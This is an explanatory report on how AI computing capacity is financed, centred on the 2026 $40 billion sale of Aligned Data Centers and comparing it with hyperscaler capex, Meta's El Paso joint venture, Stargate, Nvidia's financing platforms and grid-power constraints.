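# What the Aligned Data Centers sale shows about how AI computing capacity is financed

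## The sale of Aligned Data Centers and where its money comes from

Aligned Data Centers is a Dallas company that builds data centers and rents them out. On 21 July 2026 a group of investors finished buying it in a deal that valued the company at about $40 billion. The group includes BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, and MGX, a technology investor from Abu Dhabi. It was the largest data center acquisition on record, as Dina reported in *Aligned Data Centers sold for $40bn in record deal* (2026). Aligned supplies the land, buildings, electricity and cooling that AI companies need in growing amounts, and someone has to pay for these long before a tenant moves in.

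The industry calls such a company a data center developer. It finds a site, arranges power, puts up the building and installs cooling. Tenants normally bring their own chips, so the $40 billion bought a landlord's business and few if any of the processors inside. Some tenants are hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Others are ordinary large firms or neoclouds, which are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Aligned Data Centers (2023) described two products: colocation, in which a tenant rents space in a building that Aligned runs, and build-to-suit, in which Aligned constructs a building to one customer's needs. Developers measure both in megawatts (MW) of electrical power rather than floor space, because power limits how many chips a building can hold. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts.

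### From two sites to 51 campuses

The seller was Macquarie Asset Management, part of the Australian financial group Macquarie. It manages infrastructure funds, which pool money from pension schemes and other institutions to buy things like cell towers and power plants. According to Macquarie Asset Management (2025), one of these funds bought its first stake in Aligned in April 2018, and a successor fund bought another in July 2020. In 2018 Aligned ran two data centers, in Dallas and Phoenix, with 85 MW between them.

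Aligned grew quickly in the last years before its sale. When Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor, took a minority stake in August 2023, Aligned expected its sites to reach more than 2.5 GW. By January 2025 it was planning for more than 5 GW. When Macquarie agreed to sell on 15 October 2025, it counted 50 data centers in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, Chile and Colombia. The parties hoped to close in the first half of 2026, after regulators approved the deal, but closed three weeks later than that. At the closing, Aligned Data Centers (2026) put its portfolio at 51 campuses and more than 6.4 GW.

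The 85 MW figure covers only running capacity, while the 6.4 GW figure also includes sites that Aligned has yet to build, so comparing them does not show that the company grew 75-fold. Aligned did not publish how much of the 6.4 GW is operational. It has broken ground on a 2 GW campus at Shippingport, a former energy site, which would make up nearly a third of the 6.4 GW if the total includes it.

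### The buyers

The buyers were the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), MGX, and Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), an infrastructure investor that BlackRock owns. These buyers overlap, since MGX and GIP helped to found AIP.

BlackRock, GIP, MGX and Microsoft founded the partnership in September 2024 (BlackRock, 2025). Nvidia, xAI and Cisco joined later as "technology partners", and AIP also made agreements with GE Vernova and NextEra Energy to speed up power supply. In June 2025 the Kuwait Investment Authority, Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund, became the first anchor investor from outside the founding group (an anchor investor is a large early backer whose name helps to attract others). Temasek, Singapore's state investor, also made an anchor investment, according to its lawyers, Ropes & Gray. They date the partnership's initial closing, when a fund takes in its first binding commitments,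 to October 2025.

Nvidia's role in AIP is unclear. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Represents AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), MGX, and BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners* (2025), from the buyers' law firm, lists Nvidia as a founder, as do Temasek's lawyers, but BlackRock's earlier account does not. The change may mean that Nvidia invested money as well as lending its name, but neither law firm gives an amount. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents data centers, so both have a commercial as well as a financial interest in owning part of a developer.

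The announcements do not show how AIP, MGX and GIP divided the 100% of Aligned's equity that they bought, or how much of AIP's share belongs to each of its members. They also do not explain what happened to Mubadala's stake. Mubadala set up MGX, as Bloomberg's *BlackRock’s GIP Buys Aligned Data Centers in $40 Billion Bet* (2025) notes, so Abu Dhabi state money was probably on both sides of the sale.

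### What $40 billion means

The headline price is the enterprise value of the whole company, which is its equity plus its debt, minus its cash. Equity is what remains for the owners after the lenders are repaid. Similarly, someone who buys a $400,000 house with a $190,000 mortgage puts in $210,000 of their own money, but the house still costs $400,000.

Infrastructure Investor's *Macquarie exits Aligned Data Centers in $40bn sale to GIP consortium* (2025) reports that the buyers put in $21 billion of equity. That leaves about $19 billion of the $40 billion enterprise value, which should be debt minus whatever cash Aligned held. This estimate depends on the equity figure, which comes from a single publication. The buyers' closing announcement and Macquarie's sale announcement both give the enterprise value but not the equity.

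The headline value also needs care because companies do not all calculate it the same way. When Macquarie sold AirTrunk, another data center company, in 2024, the price of 24 billion Australian dollars (about $16 billion) included debt and planned capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and power equipment. Macquarie did not say this about the Aligned price, but if the $40 billion includes some planned spending, then part of the $19 billion is money that nobody had yet borrowed.

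Analysts like to compare deals by price per megawatt. The buyers' price of about $40 billion works out to $8 million per megawatt using Aligned's October 2025 total of 5 GW, and $6.25 million using its July 2026 total of 6.4 GW. The figure fell because the total grew while the price stayed the same, and a developer can raise its total by adding a site to its plans. Both figures also understate what a working megawatt cost. If a quarter of the 6.4 GW were running, the buyers would have paid $25 million for each running megawatt, with the land, permits and plans for the rest included. Without the actual split between running and planned capacity, the price per megawatt is close to useless as a measure of what data centers cost to build.

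AIP wants to raise $30 billion of equity. It had raised $12.5 billion by 15 January 2026, according to PYMNTS's *BlackRock Says AI Partnership Raises $12.5 Billion Toward $30 Billion Goal* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report of BlackRock's earnings call. Infrastructure Investor's *The Pipeline* (2026) gave the same total four days later. Even if AIP had put all of that into Aligned, the buyers would have needed another $8.5 billion from elsewhere to make up the $21 billion.

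AIP may have raised more before July. AlphaSense's *BlackRock Inc Earnings* (2026), a summary of BlackRock's October call, calls Aligned the partnership's first deployment but gives no newer fundraising total. More likely, much of the money never passed through AIP. MGX and GIP signed as buyers in their own right, and Bloomberg described MGX as investing alongside GIP. Milbank (2026) also disclosed that Wren House, the arm through which the Kuwait Investment Authority invests directly in infrastructure, hired its own lawyers for the acquisition, which an investor with only a share in AIP would not obviously need. This is only suggestive, but it fits a deal in which AIP was one of several sources of money and Gulf state investors supplied a substantial part of the cash.

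### Buying a company and building one

Almost none of the $40 billion paid for construction. The equity portion went to the former owners, Macquarie's two funds and their co-investors. Most of the debt portion did not change hands in the usual sense. When a company is sold, its loans either stay in place or the new owners replace them with other loans, and the tenants keep paying rent on the same buildings.

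At the closing, the buyers committed a further $5 billion of growth capital, which is new money for expanding the company. Dina's article describes the record deal as closing and then getting "$5bn bigger", which combines this money with the purchase price. The $5 billion is an eighth of the purchase price, but it is a better indicator of how much computing capacity is coming because new construction depends on it.

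The $5 billion of equity can also pay for more than $5 billion of building, because Aligned will borrow on top of it. AIP expects its $30 billion of equity to support up to $100 billion of investment, including debt. At that ratio, $5 billion would support nearly $17 billion of construction. The ratio is a goal for the whole partnership, and Aligned's may be higher or lower, but $17 billion is probably the right order of magnitude.

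Macquarie agreed to sell Aligned despite its rapid growth partly because funds like the one that first bought it take investors' money for a set number of years and then have to sell what they own to return it. That fund had held Aligned for more than seven years when it agreed to the sale. Macquarie also had its own reason to sell, since a fund manager typically earns a performance fee when it sells at a large gain. In *Investment decisions in overvalued bank drive strong results*, which covers April to September 2025, the half-year that ended shortly before Macquarie agreed to sell Aligned, Morningstar credits performance fees with lifting Macquarie's asset management revenue and welcomes the contribution from asset sales.

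Building several gigawatts of new sites also requires far more equity than two aging funds can supply, and Macquarie had already brought in outside investors in January 2025 to share the cost. A buyer with fresh money and a longer horizon can reasonably pay more for those plans than the seller could make from them. Macquarie may also have thought prices were near their peak. The record price fits that explanation as well as any other, and Macquarie had no reason to make it public.

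The payment to the old owners does affect construction indirectly. Investors who have just seen a developer sell for $40 billion will be more willing to fund the next one, since they know that someone may buy them out. How much construction this leads to is unknown.

### How Aligned pays for a data center

A developer uses different money at different stages of a project, and the money gets cheaper as the risk falls.

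Owners fund most of the first stage of a data center project with equity. At that point the project consists of a piece of land, an application for a grid connection (the utility's approval and equipment that let a site draw a given amount of power) and perhaps a prospective tenant. Any of these can fall through, which would leave a lender with little to seize. In January 2025 Aligned Data Centers (2025) announced more than $5 billion of new "primary" equity from Macquarie's funds and other large investors, meaning that the money went into the company in exchange for new shares. In the 2026 sale, by contrast, existing shares changed hands and the sellers kept the proceeds. The new owners' $5 billion of growth capital serves the same purpose as the 2025 equity.

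Once a project has land, power and preferably a signed lease, lenders will finance much of the construction. The January 2025 package included more than $7 billion of debt commitments, which are promises to lend when Aligned asks and so do not show how much it has borrowed. In March 2024, for example, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone provided an initial $600 million for one campus near Salt Lake City, according to Commercial Property Executive's *Aligned Taps $2.6B Credit Facility for Data Center Expansion*. The loan was senior and secured, meaning that Blackstone is repaid before other creditors and can take the collateral if Aligned fails to pay. It was also private credit, which is lending by investment funds, insurers and similar institutions outside banks and public bond markets. Interest runs from the day the developer draws the money, even if the building isn't ready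 for a tenant, so delays hurt a borrower most at this stage.

In March 2026 Aligned closed a less usual kind of loan, a $2.58 billion credit facility from insurers, pension funds and other institutions for projects that are well under way but not yet complete (Aligned Data Centers, 2026). PGIM, the investment arm of the insurer Prudential Financial, confirmed that it was an anchor lender. Six data centers in Dallas, Phoenix and Northern Virginia are the first collateral. The facility runs for three years, with two possible one-year extensions. It is revolving, so Aligned can borrow, repay and borrow again up to the limit. The facility can finance a succession of buildings because Aligned can add properties to the collateral pool and remove them over time, as Meghan Baivier, its finance chief, told Commercial Property Executive.

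Insurers are not usually eager to finance half-built property, and the terms of this facility had to address their reasons. An insurer collects premiums today and may owe the claims decades from now. In the meantime, regulators require it to hold some of its own money, called capital, against the risk of each investment. The requirement is small for an investment-grade loan, which has a credit rating that indicates a low risk of default. It is much larger for a riskier loan, and money held as capital cannot earn a higher return elsewhere. A loan with a good interest rate can therefore be a poor investment for an insurer simply because it is rated below investment grade.

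Milbank (2026), which advised the lenders, says that the parties designed the facility to get an investment-grade decision from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body through which American state insurance regulators set common standards. This is also why the facility is limited to late-stage projects. Baivier described them as further along "in both leasing and capital expenditure", so most of the construction risk has passed and a tenant has often signed a lease.

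Insurers get extra yield in return. On BlackRock's July 2026 earnings call, its chief executive, Larry Fink, said that insurers could earn 150 to 350 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more from private debt of this general kind than from US government bonds, according to StatementDog's transcript, *貝萊德 (BLK) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). On a loan of $100 million, that is an extra $1.5 million to $3.5 million a year. Fink sells these investments to insurers, so he has a strong incentive to make them sound attractive. Still, the range is plausible, and it explains why life insurance premiums and pension contributions now help to pay for data centers in Phoenix. Fink added that in the very large infrastructure financings BlackRock was then working on, the debt was much larger than the equity.

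The Blackstone loan, the January 2025 commitments and the insurers' facility account for at most a little over $10 billion of the $19 billion of implied debt, and only if Aligned had drawn them in full by the closing. If the $21 billion of equity is right, the other $9 billion or so must be older borrowing, new debt that the buyers took on for the purchase, or planned spending counted in the headline price. Aligned did have older borrowing, since it had sold bonds before, most recently in 2023, but it is unclear whether this came to $9 billion.

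Once a building is complete and its tenants are paying rent, the developer can replace the construction loan with cheaper debt. A week after the sale closed, Aligned Data Centers (2026) issued $1.183 billion of asset-backed securities, which are bonds to be repaid from a defined pool of income, in this case rent from 14 customers at four finished campuses. More than 90% of that rent comes from large tenants with investment-grade ratings. This matters more to bondholders than the buildings do, because they are in effect lending against the tenants' promises to pay. The bonds come in two classes, and in such deals the junior class takes losses first and earns more interest in return. Both classes have an anticipated repayment date five years out. Aligned will almost certainly need to borrow again to meet it, since five years of rent rarely pays off a data center.

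Aligned set out to raise $905 million and sold about 30% more, so demand for this kind of bond was strong in July 2026. But these bonds relied on Aligned's safest income. The company also seeks business from neoclouds, which are younger than hyperscalers and mostly less creditworthy, and bonds that relied on their rent might have sold much less well.

A made-up example shows why developers refinance this way. Suppose a campus costs $1 billion to build, with $300 million from equity and $700 million from a construction loan. Once it has tenants, investors value it at $1.3 billion and will lend 70% of that, or $910 million. The developer repays the construction loan, keeps the campus, and has $210 million left over. At the same ratio of equity to debt, that is enough equity for another $700 million of construction. The developer can therefore reuse most of the original equity without selling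 any of the campus. This works only if the campus is worth more with tenants than it cost to build. If investors value it at just $1 billion, the new bonds only cover the old loan, and the owners have to put new money into the next site.

In practice, Aligned is putting only part of the net proceeds of its July bonds into new development, which adds capacity. The rest is going towards older debts that are about to fall due and the reserve accounts that the bond terms require. The company did not publish how much of the $1.183 billion will go to new development.

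## How the deal compares with other ways of paying for AI compute

Aligned's owners and lenders pay for the buildings, and its tenants pay for the chips. Most AI compute is financed more simply, with a hyperscaler paying both to build the data center and to buy the chips.

### Hyperscalers' own spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Alphabet $51.4 billion, Microsoft $45.2 billion and Meta $34.9 billion. The Amazon and Microsoft figures include finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases even though the company pays over many years. On a cash basis, the four spent about $202 billion.

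The companies' guidance for all of 2026 totals $720 billion to $740 billion: about $220 billion from Amazon, $195 to $205 billion from Alphabet, about $170 billion from Microsoft and $135 to $145 billion from Meta. Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon's figure also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Amazon's figure may also be too low. Amazon had spent about $172 billion by the end of September, which leaves only $48 billion for the last quarter, 37% less than it spent in the third. Such a slowdown would be odd, because Amazon's chief executive says that customers take new capacity almost as fast as the company installs it.

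The four companies spend $210 billion a quarter, or about $2.3 billion a day, so Aligned's $5 billion of growth capital equals roughly two days of their spending. This comparison is a bit unfair to Aligned because most hyperscaler capex does not go into buildings. Alphabet put about 65% of its third-quarter infrastructure investment into servers and networking equipment and 35% into data centers. Microsoft spent about three-quarters of its capex on short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*. If 30% of the four companies' spending goes on buildings, Aligned's $5 billion equals about a week of their building spending. With borrowing added, Aligned might fund nearly $17 billion of construction, which equals about three and a half weeks.

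Hyperscalers used to pay for all this easily out of operating cash flow, which is the cash that a business takes in from customers after its running costs. Whatever remains after capex is free cash flow. By the third quarter of 2026, three of the four had none:

| Third quarter of 2026, $ billion | Operating cash flow | Capex (cash) | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 |
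| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | 58.0 | 39.4 | +18.6 |
| Total | 175.5 | 201.6 | −26.1 |

The Amazon figures come from 董, in *-335亿美元！亚马逊的这个数字，“吓蒙”了市场*; the Alphabet figures from Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*; and the Microsoft figures from Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, gives Meta's capex and free cash flow, which together imply its operating cash flow.

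Together the four spent about 15% more than their operations brought in that quarter, but a single quarter can mislead. A European fine and a build-up of the AI chip systems that Alphabet sells to others also reduced its cash flow. Over the twelve months to September, the four still had $62 billion of combined free cash flow, 70% less than a year earlier. Ehsan adds Oracle and counts the first nine months of 2026, finding capex of $556.9 billion against operating cash flow of $542.9 billion. That $14 billion shortfall is small for companies of this size, but it is the first in data going back to 2011, and the same five companies had a surplus of $143.5 billion a year earlier.

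They have raised money from investors to cover the gap. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter and bought back no stock. Amazon's long-term debt rose from $65.6 billion to $173.1 billion in nine months. Even Microsoft, which still covers its own spending, priced $25 billion of bonds on 29 October, its first sale of dollar bonds since 2017. Insurers and pension funds are among the biggest buyers of corporate bonds, so some of the institutions that lend to Aligned are probably also lending to its largest potential tenants.

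Lenders to hyperscalers and buyers of Aligned's July bonds carry different risks. If demand for AI falls, a hyperscaler is left with the buildings and with chips that lose value within a few years, but it can use income from advertising, software or retail to repay its bondholders. The buyers of Aligned's bonds rely on rent from four campuses.

Hyperscalers have also committed to a great deal of future spending that is not yet recorded as capex. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not started. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that these commitments stretch past 2031. Developers like Aligned are natural landlords for many such leases. These ways of paying for compute overlap, since a hyperscaler that rents a building from a developer still buys the chips for it from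 its own capex budget. Microsoft lowered its 2026 guidance by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity to it.

### Shared ownership and leasing

A hyperscaler can also rent a new data center that is mostly owned by an investor. On 28 July 2026, a week after the Aligned purchase closed, Meta (2026) announced a venture of this kind with BlackRock for a campus that Meta had already begun building in El Paso, Texas. The campus should provide 1 GW from 2028 and cost about $14 billion, according to Reuters' *Meta, BlackRock partner on US$14 billion El Paso data centre* (2026).

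Funds that BlackRock manages own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Meta agreed to contribute land and unfinished construction worth about $2.3 billion and to take $1 billion back in cash, for a net contribution of $1.3 billion. BlackRock agreed to contribute about $4.9 billion in cash. Meta's net contribution is about 21% of the combined $6.2 billion, close to its ownership share.

Debt of $12.5 billion will finance part of BlackRock's investment. That is nearly 90% of the campus's expected cost and exceeds BlackRock's 80% share of that cost, perhaps because some of the money has to cover interest until Meta starts paying rent. By comparison, debt made up just under half of Aligned's $40 billion value, and AIP as a whole expects to borrow about 70% of what it invests. Lenders can accept so much debt in El Paso both because the building has a tenant from the start and because that tenant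 is Meta.

The El Paso arrangement keeps most of the cost off Meta's balance sheet (Stanciuc, 2026, *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre*). This changes how Meta's finances look more than what Meta may have to pay. In a similar Louisiana venture, set up with the investment firm Blue Owl in October 2025, Meta took a lease with an initial term of only four years, plus options to extend. Such a short lease would normally worry lenders, who need decades of rent, so Meta gave a residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years. If Meta leaves and the campus has fallen below an agreed value, it may have to compensate the venture. If the El Paso lease has similar terms, Meta carries much of the risk of weak demand while owning a fifth of the building.

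Meta says it uses partners for the "speed and flexibility" they provide, but it also had less cash available. Its free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $784 million in the quarter before the announcement. The Louisiana and El Paso projects should cost about $41 billion together, of which Meta has committed to invest 20%, or $8.2 billion. It will start paying rent in El Paso in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029, so the ventures postpone most of the expense.

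El Paso is also a better guide to construction costs than Aligned's sale price, which covers both operating sites and planned ones. The campus costs $14 billion for a gigawatt, or about $14 million per megawatt, almost certainly excluding chips. At that price, $17 billion of construction would give Aligned about 1.2 GW, a substantial addition but less than a fifth of its 6.4 GW portfolio.

Amazon's sale of about 75% of 13 data centers to a Blackstone company, which rents them back to Amazon, is a sale and leaseback. The seller receives cash for buildings it owns and keeps using them as a tenant, but it owes rent for years, even if its own customers stop buying. Like the purchase of Aligned, Amazon's sale creates no new capacity directly. But in this case the cash goes to one of the world's largest builders of data centers, which is short of money for building more.

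### Stargate

On 21 January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX announced Stargate at the White House. It was to be a new company that would invest $500 billion over four years in data centers for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. All four were to provide equity, with SoftBank responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations. MGX, which later helped to buy Aligned, was also a founding backer of the largest AI building plan announced up to then.

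Several companies financed the first campus, in Abilene, Texas, although the announcement had suggested one company with one pool of money. The developer Crusoe built it with equity from Blue Owl and loans from JPMorgan. Oracle took a 15-year lease, bought the Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to OpenAI. The building's finances look a lot like Aligned's, since a developer borrowed against a tenant's promise to pay rent. But Oracle's ability to pay depends heavily on a single customer, OpenAI, which in 2025 was spending far more than it earned. If OpenAI cannot pay, Oracle still owes the rent and has to rent its chips to someone else.

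In September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank named five more American sites for their Stargate plan. They said these and their existing projects brought the plan to nearly 7 GW and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds that month, and in October banks arranged about $38 billion of loans for two campuses that another developer, Vantage, was building for Oracle in Texas and Wisconsin. So developers and Oracle did much of the early borrowing, rather than a central Stargate fund. Investors did not back every site. In December 2025 Blue Owl declined to finance one in Michigan that Oracle planned to use for OpenAI.

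These arrangements date from 2025, and the partners have probably changed some of them and borrowed more since. But they show that the $500 billion is a poor measure of how much money the founders had, because most of it had to come from lenders who would decide on each campus separately.

### Nvidia and outside lenders

The arrangements described so far work best for a tenant with a strong balance sheet. But AI labs and neoclouds often have to pay high interest to borrow money for chips. In August 2026, Nvidia announced agreements with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to set up what it called compute financing platforms. These would be pools of money for Nvidia's customers, with the aim of raising more than $500 billion from third parties, according to Davison (2026), in *Nvidia and partners aim to unlock $500bn in AI infrastructure spending*.

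The agreements are memorandums of understanding, which state the parties' intentions but are usually not binding. The $500 billion is to come "over time", with no end date. It is therefore much less certain than the amount the four hyperscalers have said they expect to spend in 2026, of which they had already spent over $515 billion by the end of September.

Chips are riskier collateral than buildings. A data center building can last for decades, while Alphabet assumes a useful life of six years for servers. Suppose a neocloud buys $1 billion of chips with an $800 million loan that it repays evenly over five years. After two years it still owes $480 million. If newer chips have cut the resale value to $400 million by then and the neocloud goes bankrupt, the lender loses $80 million even if it sells every chip at the market price. A neocloud is also most likely to go bankrupt when demand for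 computing is weak, which is when used chips sell for less.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that the company's chips are better collateral than this suggests, because many customers can use them and software updates extend their useful lives. He is partly right, since a lender can more easily find a new user for a widely used chip than for one designed for a single company. But Nvidia shortens the commercial life of its old chips every time it releases a much better one. Huang also has an obvious interest in persuading lenders that the chips will hold their value.

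Hyperscalers are trying similar methods. Amazon is financing purchases of Nvidia chips through an $8 billion special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up for one transaction, according to 董. The vehicle's debt is not part of the $173.1 billion on Amazon's balance sheet.

### Circular financing

Critics have accused Nvidia of circular financing since at least 2025 because it helps finance its own customers. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer or lends to it, and the customer uses the money to buy the supplier's products. The supplier then records a sale that it funded itself. Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent lent heavily to their customers in the late 1990s. When many of those customers failed, the equipment makers lost both the loans and future orders.

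Criticism of Nvidia grew after it signed a letter of intent in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, a heavy user of its chips. Such an investment could pay off, since Nvidia's shares in OpenAI would be valuable if OpenAI found enough paying users. The danger is that others treat the chip sales as independent evidence of demand, then borrow and build based on that evidence.

Nvidia and Microsoft are both in AIP, so critics could extend the charge of circular financing to the purchase of Aligned. For Nvidia the circle is incomplete, because its money would pay for Aligned's buildings and it would benefit only when a tenant chose to fill them with its products. Its incentive is still large. Judging by how Alphabet and Microsoft divide their spending, every dollar of data center construction goes with two or three dollars of equipment, much of it chips. Nvidia could therefore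 gain from a building that earned its owners a poor return, and might support one that a purely financial investor would reject.

Microsoft's position is different because it rents data centers. If it rents from Aligned, it gets some of its rent back as a part-owner. But a tenant with a 5% stake would get back at most five cents of every dollar of profit, so it would have little reason to rent space it does not need. A more realistic concern is that Microsoft could get better access to scarce buildings than its competitors.

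Nvidia told analysts in November 2025 that it does not rely on financing its customers to increase its revenue. In the August 2026 announcement, it says that the money will come from third parties and that the lenders will "independently underwrite" the projects, meaning that they will judge for themselves whether borrowers can repay. This supports Nvidia's claim if the lenders also bear the losses, but the claim would be much weaker if Nvidia guaranteed the loans or agreed to take the first losses, since it would then be supporting its own sales without putting up cash at the start.

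Nobody outside AIP knows how much cash Nvidia and Microsoft have put into it, so outsiders cannot work out how large either circular flow of money is. AIP also includes investors that do not sell chips, such as the Kuwait Investment Authority and Temasek, which makes it less likely that it bought Aligned mainly to help Nvidia. On the available evidence, the case that the Aligned purchase was circular financing is weak.

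It is stronger for direct investments in AI labs, which hyperscalers also make. Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI, and both labs rent computing power from their investors. Amazon (2026) recorded $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic investments in the third quarter of 2025. Its cloud sales grew 39% over the following year, and Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* shows $677 billion of contracted business not yet recorded as revenue. Much of this growth comes from ordinary customers, but some comes from labs spending money that their cloud providers invested in them, and the headline figures do not separate the two.

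### The routes side by side

BlackRock appears in three of the five routes below, and Blackstone is lending to or buying from companies in several of them, so the routes share more investors than is apparent from the table. The sizes are not directly comparable because they include a year's spending, the cost of one campus, and long-term targets.

| Route | Main sources of money | Owner of building; owner of chips | Who pays if demand falls | Size |
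|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler capex | Operating cash flow, bonds, new shares | Hyperscaler; hyperscaler | The hyperscaler | $720–740 billion planned for 2026 |
| Shared ownership, as in El Paso | BlackRock's funds, their lenders, Meta | Joint venture; probably Meta | Meta under its lease, then the venture's owners and lenders | $14 billion |
| Stargate, as in Abilene | Developers' investors, banks, Oracle | Developer's venture; Oracle | OpenAI under its contract, then Oracle, then the developer and its lenders | $500 billion announced in 2025 |
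| Nvidia's financing platforms | Investment firms and their clients | Depends on the project; customer or financing company | The customer, then its lenders | Over $500 billion sought, no deadline |
| Aligned | AIP, MGX, GIP and lenders | Aligned; usually the tenant | Tenants until their leases end, then Aligned's owners, then its lenders | $5 billion of growth capital, perhaps $17 billion with debt |

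## Electricity shortages and the risk of building too much

Aligned's new owners can supply money faster than utilities can supply electricity. A finished data center earns nothing until it has power, and getting power can take longer than construction. In the debate over whether developers are building too much, optimists say the electricity shortage prevents an oversupply of data centers.

### How a site gets power

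A developer first asks the local utility for a certain amount of power by a certain date. The utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load during the hours of highest demand each year. If they can't, it works out what it has to build and how much of the cost the developer must pay or guarantee. The developer then signs an agreement, usually puts down a deposit, and waits while the utility orders transformers and builds lines. Even after the grid connection is ready, the utility may deliver the full amount of power in stages over several years.

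In Glendale, Arizona, Aligned is building a 72 MW data center, one of four it plans on a 100-acre campus. The local utility is providing a new 230-kilovolt transmission line for the campus, according to the City of Glendale's *Aligned Data Centers Breaks Ground In Glendale*. A new line solves a shortage of local power lines but not a regional shortage of power plants to meet peak demand, and a developer can face both shortages at once.

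Building new substations, lines and power plants can delay a grid connection by up to seven years, according to Macquarie's *Accelerating data centre interconnection in power constrained, high-risk grid markets*. Macquarie had invested in a company that sells a faster alternative, so it had a reason to choose a high number. But in 2024 Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia, gave a similar upper limit for large new sites. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years, a year less than the longest delay.

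### Aligned's battery and fuel cells

The utility initially estimated that Aligned's campus in Hillsboro, Oregon, would have to wait several years for a grid connection. In October 2025 Aligned announced that Calibrant Energy, which builds on-site power systems, would install a battery at the campus that can supply 31 MW for two hours. Utilities size their lines for the few hours when customers use the most electricity, so many lines have spare capacity the rest of the time. If the campus runs partly on its battery during those peak hours, the utility can connect it before finishing grid upgrades. Aligned planned to have the battery running in 2026 and expected it to bring the site online years earlier.

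Two hours of storage can cover a short evening peak, but it would not get a campus through several days of extreme cold, when demand stays high overnight and the battery has little chance to recharge. The project is also small relative to Aligned's plans, since 31 MW is about half a percent of its 6.4 GW portfolio. Lenders seem willing to finance similar projects. In November 2026, Calibrant Energy (2026) closed a $145 million debt facility, led by the bank Investec, for projects that include a battery for a hyperscale data center customer in the eastern United States.

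Aligned's plan for Shippingport, Pennsylvania, is more ambitious. The Bruce Mansfield coal plant there closed in 2019, and the Frontier Group bought the site in 2022. Aligned paid Frontier $223 million for 651 acres in July 2026, according to Baxtel's *Aligned*, a data center directory entry. In September, Aligned announced the start of construction on the 2 GW campus, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reported in *A massive data center breaks ground near former coal plant campus* (2026). The first of three data center buildings is due in 2029.

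Aligned intends to make its own electricity there with solid oxide fuel cells, which turn natural gas into power through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Diesel generators would provide emergency power. The plan has changed since February, when the borough's lawyer expected two gas-based generators to power the campus at first, according to *Sprawling data center campus proposed next to old Bruce Mansfield power plant* (Troy, 2026). The lawyer added that Frontier might eventually supply the campus from the old coal plant, which Frontier is converting into a 3.6 GW gas plant.

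Aligned avoids the wait for a grid connection by making its own power, but it needs a state air permit to do so. Pennsylvania's environmental regulator plans to approve the permit, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *DEP Ready to OK Gas Fuel Cells* (2026). Many people opposed it at a public hearing on 3 December, while building unions and economic development groups spoke in favor, according to Jad's *As residents worry about emissions* (2026). Only four residents had attended a zoning hearing in January. Aligned started building almost three months before the December hearing, so its owners would bear the cost if the state refused the permit or opponents delayed it in court.

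The *2025 PA Energy and Innovation Summit Fact Sheet* from Senator McCormick's office (2026) puts the project at roughly $10 billion, which looks low for 2 GW. Meta's El Paso campus is expected to cost $14 million per megawatt. At that rate, the buildings alone would cost $28 billion, so the $10 billion probably covers only part of the campus.

The land cost about $343,000 an acre, in a borough with around 150 residents. Old industrial sites can sell for high prices because they often have "robust existing utility infrastructure" and suitable zoning, as an Aligned executive told Congress in *Written Testimony of David W. Robinson* (2026), although many also need expensive cleanup. But the land price works out to only about $110,000 per megawatt, less than 1% of El Paso's construction cost. A developer can therefore pay a large premium for the right land without adding much to the total cost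 of a campus.

### New rules for large users

Aligned has sites in Northern Virginia, Ohio and Chicago, all on the grid that PJM Interconnection runs from Virginia to Illinois. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity trade between states, oversees PJM. In June 2026 FERC told regional grid operators to address its concerns about large electricity users. One commissioner said FERC would dictate the solutions if they did not, according to Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*.

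PJM wanted large users to "bring your own new capacity" by arranging new power plants to match their demand. Under its plan, PJM could have cut power to those that did not. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October. It found that the proposal for cutting power intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, as Howland reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026).

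PJM tried again on 16 November, proposing to study requests from large users and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A joint review makes sense because a new plant near a data center may reduce the need for long-distance lines. But the one-year limit covers only the study, and any construction that follows could take much longer. The proposal is not yet in force. PJM and four other grid operators submitted reforms that take different approaches (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). A developer choosing a site in December 2026 therefore can't be sure which rules will apply when it connects.

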